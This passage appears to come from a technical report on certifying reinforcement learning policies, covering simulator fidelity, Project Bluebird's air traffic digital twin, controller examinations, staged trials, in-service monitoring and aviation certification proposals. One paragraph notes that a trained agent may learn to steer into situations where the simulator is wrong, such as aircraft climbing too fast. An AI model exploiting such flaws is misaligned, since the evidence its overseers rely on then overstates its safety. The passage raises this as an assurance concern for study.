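|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated inputs match those of the deployed system | Park the vehicle at measured positions and compare all 48 readings with the simulated ones, including noise and delay |
| Accuracy | The simulator reproduces real dynamics | Replay the wheel speeds from a recorded mission in the simulator and compare the two paths to the end |
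| Completeness | The simulator covers the operating environment | List the conditions at the site, such as slopes, wet floors and moving people, and check that each can occur |
| Balance | Training explores widely and revisits states where appropriate | Count the episodes in each class of scenario from the hazard analysis |

A simulator can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. A perfect model of a dry floor is accurate but incomplete if the site floods. Balance also means different things at different stages. Developers may want half of all training episodes to start near the obstacle because the vehicle struggles there. Testers estimating a collision rate need the mix of starts that the vehicle will meet in service, or weights that correct for the difference.

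These problems do not arise in the published example because its vehicle exists only in Safety-Gymnasium. Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator can "perfectly" capture the vehicle's dynamics and environment, so e is effectively zero. They planned to repeat the task with a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training it in a different simulator, and described the evidence for that step as an added challenge.

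They also expect that some physical systems will need further training after simulation, and point out that the four properties apply to the physical training site too. Because this training changes the policy, the simulated results describe an earlier version, and the team has to verify the new one.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Engineers can check an air traffic control simulator against decades of recorded operations, but they can't use trial and error with real aircraft. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It develops AI agents that give instructions to aircraft in *en route* airspace, where aircraft fly at high altitude between airports. Controllers there must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

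The agents are trained and tested in a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match a particular physical system and updated with its data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin represents the airspace of the London Area Control Centre. The twin draws on data from more than 20 million flights since 2016, with radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and weather. The user chooses one or more of the 32 sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft in those sectors follow the agent's instructions, while the rest of the traffic repeats its recorded movements and cannot react to anything the agent does.

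Two aircraft of the same type can respond quite differently to the same instruction, because their weights, their airlines' procedures and their pilots' reaction times differ. The standard performance model, BADA, predicts only one path for each aircraft type. The twin keeps BADA's physics but makes some of its quantities random. For a descending aircraft, for example, the drag at altitude h is

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

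where μ is the average curve learned from past flights, and each φ is a typical way in which flights depart from it. The program draws the weights α at random for each aircraft, does the same for airspeed, and then solves BADA's energy equation to get the path. It also hides the true wind from the agent, which sees only a forecast.

Pepper and colleagues give two reasons for this randomness. An agent trained on identical, noise-free flights may learn those exact flights and do badly with real ones. A safety test also has to include unlikely but plausible climb rates and delays. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, which matters because reinforcement learning takes many thousands of simulated hours.

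### How closely the twin matches real flights

To test the twin, Pepper and colleagues compared its single most likely path for each descending Boeing 737-800 with real traffic from a week in July 2019. The average error was 16.8 knots for airspeed, against 23.0 for BADA, and 566 feet per minute for the rate of descent, against 1,009. This is a clear improvement, but if an error of 566 feet per minute lasted two minutes in the same direction, the predicted altitude would be off by more than the entire vertical separation. The training data came from July to September 2019, a period that includes the test week. Even if the developers held the tested flights back from training, the result doesn't show how well the model predicts traffic in winter or under a later year's procedures.

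They also checked whether the random paths vary as much as real ones. For the time a 737-800 takes to finish its descent, the average gap between the simulated and real distributions (the Wasserstein distance) was 31.8 seconds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, was 0.158. So although the curves look alike on a graph, there is some length of time for which the twin's share of aircraft that have finished descending is wrong by about 16 percentage points. If an outcome requirement concerned that event, for example by requiring an aircraft to be level before it reaches the next sector, the simulated probability of meeting it could be 16 points too high.

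A separate part of the twin imitates the simulator at NATS's training college, where trainee controllers practise on a fictional sector called Medway. The team fed the twin the instructions that trainees had given in 31 practice exercises and compared the aircraft positions with those in the original exercises every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would have a negligible effect on the conflicts in the exercises. The average errors were well below both figures in every exercise.

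Those thresholds are half the required separation, so two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart in one simulator could be at the same point in the other without either exceeding a threshold. The measured errors make this unlikely. In the three exercises later used to test agents, the mean horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, although up to 8% of aircraft exceeded a threshold and needed a manual check. These results are strong evidence that the twin reproduces the college's exercises, but they compare one simulator with another, so they are not evidence of how real aircraft behave.

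### A separate assurance case for the simulator

The project requires a separate argument for the twin's quality. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument as an assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case but can concern any property. Its top claim is that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses, here training and testing agents. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing.

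The argument follows the data through the system:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The twin's virtual airspace matches the processed data.
3. The predicted flight paths match a replay of the recorded flights.
4. The agents receive correct information, and assessors can measure and understand what they do.

Each step relies on the one before it. Separating the steps helps engineers trace an error to its source. If an aircraft is in the wrong place even in a replay, the prediction model cannot be the cause.

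Keane and colleagues describe their case as a map of the evidence that the project must produce and the thresholds it must meet, and they do not yet claim that the twin has passed. Some thresholds are still missing. For example, they do not say how far simulated distributions can be from real ones before the twin fails, and they start by checking whether the curves look similar. They also report that the twin cannot represent holding patterns or conditional instructions, and that it treats "at least this speed" as "exactly this speed". Emergencies such as radio failures require manual set-up. For operational use, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and high quantiles of the error instead of averages.

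They also ask whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents, and assume for now that this is possible. There is good reason to doubt it, because the recorded flights all followed instructions from human controllers. The comparisons therefore measure the twin's errors in situations that humans create, and a trained agent may create others. If the twin lets aircraft climb slightly too fast in some rare situation, an agent that gains from fast climbs will learn to create that situation, and the average error over ordinary traffic will barely reflect the flaw. Developers can reduce the problem by checking the twin again in the situations that the finished agent produces most often, where similar real flights exist for comparison.

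### Outcomes for a reinforcement learning agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on the project, describes an agent that uses a small neural network and was trained in the twin. The agent receives the distances and bearings between aircraft, their vertical separation and their deviation from planned routes, and responds by changing an aircraft's heading or altitude. The reward favours keeping aircraft safely separated and close to their planned routes with few instructions.

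The corresponding outcome measures are losses of separation and deviation from the route, and they conflict much as SR3 and SR1 do. An agent can increase separation by sending aircraft on long detours. Keane and colleagues would expect an agent to maintain separation at all times, but only to match experienced controllers on other measures, such as leaving the sector at the agreed point. They plan to test for this statistically. No number of trials can establish that an agent always maintains separation, so a verifiable requirement would need to set a very low limit on the probability of a loss.

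The agent also has to give instructions that a pilot could use. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained policies on small changes of heading or level, with a penalty for frequent instructions. A separate program, used only after training, merges each burst of small changes into one normal instruction. In tests of lateral navigation, a policy with five possible actions performed about as well as one with 37. Verifiers have to test the policy and the merging program together, because a policy that was safe when it turned an aircraft in several small steps may not be safe when the pilot is told to make one large turn.

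### The controllers' examination

Counting losses of separation gives little information unless the test is very large, so the project also asks human experts to judge the agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the examination that NATS trainees take after a five-month basic course. The UK's aviation regulator sets requirements for the course. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises but, like human trainees, they don't see the examination exercises in advance.

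Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulated exercises. An instructor watches each exercise, grades the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and writes a report. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The test leaves out radio communication and human factors, on which NATS also grades its trainees.

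Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, neither of which used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. In the table, "pass" means a satisfactory mark and "fail" means an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling technique | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
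| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The assessors failed both agents on safety although neither had lost separation. In Hawk's case they noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. For example, if one aircraft has to climb past another, the controller can stop it 1,000 feet below the other until they have passed. Letting it climb straight through because it should be clear in time does not ensure separation, even if the aircraft stay apart.

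This standard matters for the simulation-to-reality gap because the first instruction is safe whether the real aircraft climbs faster or slower than the simulated one, while the second is safe only if the simulator's climb rate is about right. An agent that ensures separation is therefore much less vulnerable to errors in the twin than one that only achieves it, although both would score the same on a count of losses. The count is also very weak evidence here, since with no losses in three exercises, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a loss per exercise is 63%.

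Engineers can turn part of this judgement into an outcome measure. The twin's "technical safety" measure projects flight paths forward with wide margins of uncertainty and checks whether the aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. It resembles the reachability analysis described earlier and can run on every simulated flight, including those an instructor has no time to watch.

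Expert grades also contain errors. Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64. This is far above chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about humans, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor gave it. Hawk's improvement should also be treated with some caution, because the project seems to have used the same three exercises in both rounds, and Hawk's developers had read the first reports before they revised it. Keane and colleagues want agents to face all 12 versions of the examination, which would reduce this problem.

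### From simulation to live traffic

After simulation, a team can give the agent more influence in stages and measure the outcomes at each one. The first stage is often a *shadow trial*, in which the agent receives live data but nobody acts on its instructions. Project Bluebird has access to a live data feed and aims to run such a trial for a sector of airspace.

A shadow trial is a good test of relevance because the agent has to work with real data, which arrive late, incomplete or with errors. It also shows whether the twin predicts tomorrow's traffic as well as it reproduced last year's. But it cannot measure the outcomes of the agent's decisions. If the agent would have turned an aircraft left and the controller sends it straight on, the radar shows only the result of going straight on. The team has to simulate the left turn in the twin, so the result still depends on the twin's accuracy.

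In the next stage, a human can decide whether to act on the agent's advice. The case study describes a trial in one London sector, where the agent recommends instructions and a controller accepts, changes or rejects them. The policy stays fixed throughout. A safety officer watches, the system records every recommendation and response, and an oversight board decides whether to continue. Both the trial and the agent's earlier pass in the controllers' examination are hypothetical.

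The outcomes of such a trial depend on both the controller and the agent. Suppose the controller rejects 20 of 1,000 recommendations, including three that would have led to a loss of separation. The radar record shows no losses, so the team has to examine the rejected recommendations as well as the outcomes. The controller may also catch fewer dangerous recommendations over time because, as the case study warns, people who mostly watch an automated system lose track of the situation.

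The US Federal Aviation Administration will also limit a different tool to giving advice in a small area at first. The tool recommends routes and schedules to traffic managers. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), it will begin at three airports around Washington, and human controllers will still keep aircraft apart.

The delivery vehicle could go through similar stages. It might first drive in an empty hall with foam in place of the obstacle, then on real routes with an operator at a stop button, and then alone. At the second stage, the team should record each press of the button and check whether the vehicle would have crashed without it. Otherwise the collision rate will look too low, because it will leave out the crashes the operator prevented.

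### Monitoring the same outcomes in service

The simplest way to check a simulated result is to keep measuring the same outcome in operation, using the same definitions. If the simulator recorded a collision whenever the vehicle's centre came within 0.1 metres of the obstacle, but the operator records only damaged vehicles, the two rates are not comparable. The operator also has to record every mission, including the successful ones, because calculating a rate requires the total number of missions.

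AMLAS already requires a log of erroneous outputs. Imrie and colleagues extend this to sequences of states for reinforcement learning, since an error may develop over many timesteps. For the vehicle, they propose recording its behaviour, in particular when it crashes or enters an unsafe zone, and then finding the immediate state and action that led to the fault. But these may come too late in the sequence to show the cause. A vehicle that hits an obstacle at timestep 80 may have made its mistake at timestep 50, when it entered a gap too narrow to turn in. With the whole sequence, engineers can start the simulator from the situation recorded at timestep 50 and see whether it also predicts a crash. If it does, the policy is at fault and more simulated training might help. If it doesn't, the simulator may be wrong, and more training in it could make matters worse.

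One possible repair is a *shield*, a program that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe. Adding a shield changes the system, so the team has to measure all its outcomes again. For example, a shield that stops the vehicle in front of the obstacle prevents a collision but could leave the vehicle in an unsafe zone until its energy runs out, which would break SR1 and SR2.

Results in service can contradict the simulator before they show that the vehicle has exceeded its limit. Suppose the vehicle has 13 collisions in its first 100 real missions. If the true rate were exactly 10%, there would be about a 20% chance of at least that many, so SR3 may still hold. But if the true rate were the simulated 5.4%, the chance would be only 0.3%. The operator should then stop relying on the simulated result and base any claim about the vehicle on the real missions alone until engineers find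 the cause of the discrepancy.

A lifetime average can hide a recent change. If the vehicle collides on 5% of its first 1,000 missions and worn tyres then raise the rate to 15%, the overall average takes another 1,000 missions and 150 more collisions to reach 10%. An average over the latest 200 missions reaches 10% after about 100 missions. A shorter window reacts faster but causes more false alarms.

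Waiting for losses of separation to occur is unacceptable, so the operator has to monitor earlier signs, such as instructions that do not ensure separation or recommendations that the controller rejects. Another sign, from the case study, is a sudden fall in the agent's estimate of its future reward. According to the case study, however, a low estimate means less expected reward, not necessarily danger. The estimate also comes from training in the twin, so it may be misleading in situations that the twin represents badly.

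Some changes should suspend the claim before any outcome gets worse. Keane and colleagues want to monitor live whether traffic and weather stay within the range for which the twin's accuracy is known. Outside that range, the twin would warn the agents not to rely on its predictions, and in a future operational system an agent could hand back control. The twin would also issue a warning when the live data are too old. A new version of the policy, a different sensor or a rearranged warehouse also suspends the claim, because the combination in use is no longer the one that was tested.

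The operator can sometimes keep the system running after withdrawing the claim. If all the extra collisions happen on a wet floor, the operator can restrict the vehicle to dry days and keep the claim for those, as long as enough dry missions support it. If an air traffic agent stops, a human controller must take over within seconds. Controllers can do this only if they stay in practice and the sector never carries more traffic than they can handle without the agent.

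## What certification proposals ask for besides outcomes

A policy can meet every outcome requirement and still not be approved, because aviation regulators also expect evidence about how software works, how it behaves in abnormal conditions and what happens when someone changes it. Researchers have proposed ways to supply this evidence for reinforcement learning, mainly by checking the policy's actions and setting requirements for its training.

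### Objections to relying on outcomes alone

Developers of aircraft software must link each function to a written requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. Engineers also examine what happens after equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The delivery vehicle's policy fits this process poorly because no identifiable part of the neural network is responsible for avoiding the obstacle. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

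Two policies with the same failure rate can need different repairs, which is one reason to examine a policy's internal workings. Suppose two vehicles each collide on 5% of missions, one because it detects thin obstacles too late and the other because it turns too slowly around wide ones. If the operator switches to a thinner obstacle, the first vehicle will probably collide more often and the second less often.

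Trials also cover only the situations the simulator can produce. The vehicle's trials always included exactly one obstacle, so even a million trials would give no direct evidence about a hall with two.

Outcome evidence is still necessary despite both objections. An engineer who knows exactly why a vehicle turns too slowly still has to run it to find out how often it crashes.

### The Delft framework

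*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), a proposal from Delft University of Technology, covers training, testing and later updates. It sorts applications into four levels, based partly on their worst foreseeable failure. At Level A, that failure is catastrophic and could kill many people. At Level B it could still be fatal, at Level C it could injure a few people, and at Level D it only reduces safety margins and a human operator can compensate. The level also depends on whether the policy advises a person or acts by itself. Applicants must meet the requirements of their own level and every level below it, and should choose the stricter level when in doubt.

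The table gives the main requirements for a policy that uses a neural network. "Machine" means whatever the policy controls, such as an aircraft.

| | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Examples of success in expected cases | Examples that fairly represent the expected range | Use only in tested combinations of state and action | Same as Level B |
| Simulated environment | Declaration that it is a fair representation | Proof of a good degree of similarity | Proof of similarity, with tests of the main uncertainties | High-fidelity simulator or safe real environment, with tests of all uncertainties |
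| Simulated machine | Declaration that it is a fair representation | Use cases that show this | Highly faithful model, and safeguards that detect unexpected performance | Training with real data from the machine, and safeguards that limit the policy's control |
| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | No forbidden actions in common sequences either | No temporary "bad" states | Safeguards and contingency plans for undesirable actions |
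| Hazards | Declaration that tests covered a fair number of cases | Extensive tests over the expected range | Safeguards against rare events | Tests of worst cases, and safeguards that predict hazards |
| Updates | Declaration that existing functions still work | New robustness tests | New certification after retraining | New certification after any change |

Ribeiro and colleagues call this an initial framework, and many of its terms still need definitions. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what counts as a "fair" or "highly faithful" simulation. To settle this, they would need numerical comparisons like those for Project Bluebird's digital twin. The framework also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Applicants must state how well they understand the probability and impact of each hazard, but the limit on failures has to come from elsewhere, such as an outcome requirement.

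Assessors could disagree even about which level applies. In a table of published research, Ribeiro and colleagues give "autonomous air traffic control" the lower of their two autonomy ratings, which they define as decision support. Another assessor might well give it the higher rating.

The framework, read literally, would bar neural networks from Levels A and B. Its Level B requirements for the simulated environment include a full analysis of all states and actions, with no exception for neural networks. But Ribeiro and colleagues accept that nobody can fully analyse a neural network's policy, because the number of possible states is almost infinite. The requirement may be a copying error, since almost the same words appear in their requirements for simpler policies that store every state and action in a table.

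Their alternative for neural networks, to permit only tested combinations of state and action, is also hard to apply. The vehicle's 48 readings depend on the relative positions of the goal, the obstacle and the eight zones, which take twenty numbers to describe. Dividing each number into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ combinations, or at least 10¹⁵ if it doesn't matter which zone is which. The verifiers' largest set of trials contained about 700,000 timesteps. Almost every situation on a new mission would therefore count as untested, unless engineers count situations close enough to a tested one as covered. They would then have to define "close enough" and show that the network does nothing surprising between tested situations.

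Ribeiro and colleagues suggest partial explanations for networks that nobody can analyse completely. One technique, the Shapley method, divides a change in the output among the inputs. Suppose the policy sets the left wheel to 0.2 when all readings have typical values. It sets the wheel to 0.5 if only the obstacle readings take their current values, to 0.3 if only the goal readings do, and to 0.8 if both do. The obstacle readings add 0.3 if they change first and 0.5 if they change after the goal readings, so their average contribution is 0.4. The goal readings account for the other 0.2 of the increase. An engineer would learn that the vehicle is turning mainly because of the obstacle, which could help to trace a fault, but not whether it is turning soon enough.

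### Checking single actions

The requirement for a *state-to-action map*, which lists what the policy does in each state, has a precedent in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017). Their example is an automatic gearbox that learns when to change gear. The controller observes the car's speed, the engine speed and the current gear, and it can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. Two of the eight requirements for the controller forbid it from shifting down in first gear or up in fifth.

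A program can check a policy like this completely by looking up the chosen action in every state. If the car's speed takes whole values from 0 to 30 metres per second and the engine speed takes 11 values, then with the car's five gears there are 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states.

The result also doesn't depend on how well the simulator models movement. Suppose engineers prove that the delivery vehicle never drives both wheels forward at full speed when its sensors put the obstacle less than 0.3 metres ahead. The proof still holds on a slippery floor, but the collision rate measured in simulation may no longer be accurate, because a real vehicle could slide into the obstacle after choosing an acceptable action.

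An action rule can also catch behaviour that the outcome requirements miss, such as always driving in reverse.

The check covers only the actions the policy has learned to choose. While the gearbox controller is still learning, it sometimes picks actions at random to test their effects. If it does so at 1% of decisions and all three actions are equally likely, it tries to shift down at one in 300 decisions in first gear, on average. Over 100 decisions in first gear, the chance of at least one attempt is about 28%, even if the learned policy never shifts down there. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore suggest that a monitor could intercept forbidden actions and make the controller choose again.

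Two more of their requirements are outcome requirements, because they limit engine speed, which depends on how the car responds. The controller must not let the engine exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute, or fall below 1,000 in any gear but first. To check these requirements before a shift, the verifier needs a model of the car, and van Wesel and Goodloe suggest limiting the probability of a violation, for example to 1 in 100,000. They do not specify whether this limit applies to each shift or a whole journey. If it applies to each shift, a journey with 1,000 shifts could have about a 1% chance of over-revving the engine.

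### When every action is permitted but the sequence is unsafe

A rapid series of gear changes can be harmful even when each change is harmless on its own. Van Wesel and Goodloe forbid two consecutive shifts and require a minimum number of steps between any two shifts. A program can check both rules from the recorded actions alone.

Even such a simple rule can conflict with an outcome. Suppose the minimum gap between shifts is one second and a car in fifth gear brakes hard from 60 km/h. It stops in about two seconds, which leaves time for only three downshifts, so it comes to rest in second gear with the engine below 1,000 revolutions per minute. The controller has to break either the gap rule or the engine-speed requirement. Engineers can decide which violation does less harm only by considering the consequences of each.

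Most dangerous sequences are harder to recognise, because the danger depends on where the actions lead. For example, the delivery vehicle might enter an unsafe zone and reach a point where its policy drives forward, and a moment later the readings might make it drive back. Its policy has no memory, so if it returns to the same point at the same speed and heading, it will repeat the loop until its energy runs out. Both actions are permitted, but after 20 timesteps the goods are probably lost.

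No rule that restricts single actions based on the policy's inputs can prevent this loop without also forbidding something harmless. The 48 readings don't include the time already spent in unsafe zones, so the state-to-action map has the same entry for the loop's first timestep as for its twenty-first. A rule against driving back in that state would stop the loop, but it would also stop a vehicle that needed to back out once. Testers can find the fault by running the policy and counting the timesteps spent in unsafe zones, which is the outcome measure for SR2.

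Ribeiro and colleagues require an analysis of action sequences from Level C upwards. But as van Wesel and Goodloe explain, verifying sequences in advance generally requires a model of the environment, since without one any action could lead to any state. So sequence analysis depends on the simulator's accuracy, just as trials do. Ribeiro and colleagues also concentrate on common states and normal operations. A loop that occurs on one mission in 1,000 could easily be missing from such an analysis, although it would probably appear in a few thousand random trials.

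Their ban on temporary "bad" states at Level B would exclude the loop, but it is too strict for the vehicle. If being in an unsafe zone counts as a bad state, the vehicle may never enter one, whereas SR2 permits up to 20 timesteps. A vehicle whose goal was surrounded by unsafe zones could then never reach it. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise a related problem in training, where blocking some states limits exploration and may produce a worse policy. A complete ban is better suited to immediate harm, such as a collision between two aircraft, than to harm that builds up over time.

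### Conditions outside the tested range

A certificate based on trials needs a way to recognise situations the trials did not cover. Van Wesel and Goodloe first list the assumptions behind the gearbox: the car moves forward, the road is no steeper than 20%, and the sensors are accurate to within 5%. Some of these depend on further assumptions. A sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range, for example, so a very cold day could undermine both the training data and the policy trained on them. Van Wesel and Goodloe would measure the slope with an accelerometer while the car is driving and treat a slope above 20% as an early warning.

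Assumptions about the whole machine also have to be translated into limits on what the policy receives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a process for this, using aircraft collision avoidance as the example. The process starts with how people will use the system and the conditions it will operate in, then derives the learned component's operating domain. For the vehicle, "a dry hall measuring 4 by 4 metres" might become limits on distance readings, sensor noise and the delay before the wheels respond. The distances could not exceed the hall's diagonal, about 5.7 metres.

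Checking each sensor reading against its own limits can miss combinations of readings that never occurred in training. In a hall with two obstacles, the obstacle sensors might show 0.5 metres on both the left and the right at once. Each value occurred many times in the training trials, but the two never occurred together because those trials had only one obstacle. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest checking whether the whole input resembles the training data, though they concede that this is difficult.

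A monitor can also raise too many alarms. Suppose each of the 48 readings is outside its tested range at one timestep in 1,000. If these events were independent, the monitor would raise an alarm at 4.7% of timesteps and on almost every mission of 140 timesteps. In practice the alarms would cluster and affect fewer missions, but a delivery system that keeps stopping is not useful. The developers have to measure how often the monitor interrupts a mission and include those interruptions in the arrival rate.

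Ribeiro and colleagues require safeguards against rare events at Level B. At Level A, the safeguards must also predict any state or action outside the tested range. These safeguards are a sensible addition to outcome requirements, but as with a shield, the team has to measure the outcomes again after adding them.

### Changes to a certified policy

A correction to conventional software may affect only a few lines of code. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so it may alter the vehicle's driving in situations unrelated to the original fault. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat a retrained policy as a new one at Levels A and B. At Level B, but not at Level A, developers can certify training for additional situations separately if they show that it leaves the existing behaviour unchanged.

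If the same network handles both old and new situations, developers will find it hard to show that its existing behaviour is unchanged. They could instead add a specialist policy for the new situations, as He and colleagues did for their walking robot. The original policy then responds to each state as before, but the specialist may hand back control in a position that the original rarely reached, so the combined system still needs new trials.

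Van Wesel and Goodloe are more open to policies that continue to learn in service. They propose checking only the states that an update has changed. This works for the gearbox because each update to its table changes few entries, but a single update to the vehicle's network can affect its response to every possible set of readings. Under the Level A rule, each update would require a new certificate, which in practice rules out learning in service.

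A strict rule can also delay repairs. Suppose a known fault causes one collision in 500 missions and the operator runs 1,000 missions a month. If recertification takes six months, there will be about 12 more collisions before it is finished, unless the operator suspends the service or avoids the conditions that trigger the fault. The time recertification takes depends on the evidence required. A team can rerun the outcome trials automatically with new random seeds and the same pass mark, but experts may need much longer to review new explanations, action maps and safeguards.

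### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to extend its guidance to reinforcement learning. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that EASA's 2023 guidance covered only supervised learning, although EASA planned to widen it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to the announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. In September, EASA still called the document a proposed issue.

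The concept paper is technical guidance, while binding rules follow a separate process. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it does not cover a policy that flies an aircraft without human involvement. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

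A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September describes more broadly the evidence it expects. Applicants should show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, which is largely a matter of outcomes, and should also address explainability, human oversight, ethics and monitoring in service. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, and the level of explanation to suit the safety and operational context. This is less demanding than requiring that people can follow all of a system's processing before it is accepted.

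Some of the paper's questions still fit supervised learning better. One is how the developers selected and labelled their datasets, but the delivery vehicle has no labelled dataset. The equivalent questions would be about the simulator, the scenario distribution and the reward.

EASA also proposes in the paper that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs for a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A simulator that uses learned models of aircraft movement could count as such a tool. Its developers might have to qualify it before anyone could use its collision rates as evidence, unless someone checked those rates independently, for example against recorded flights.
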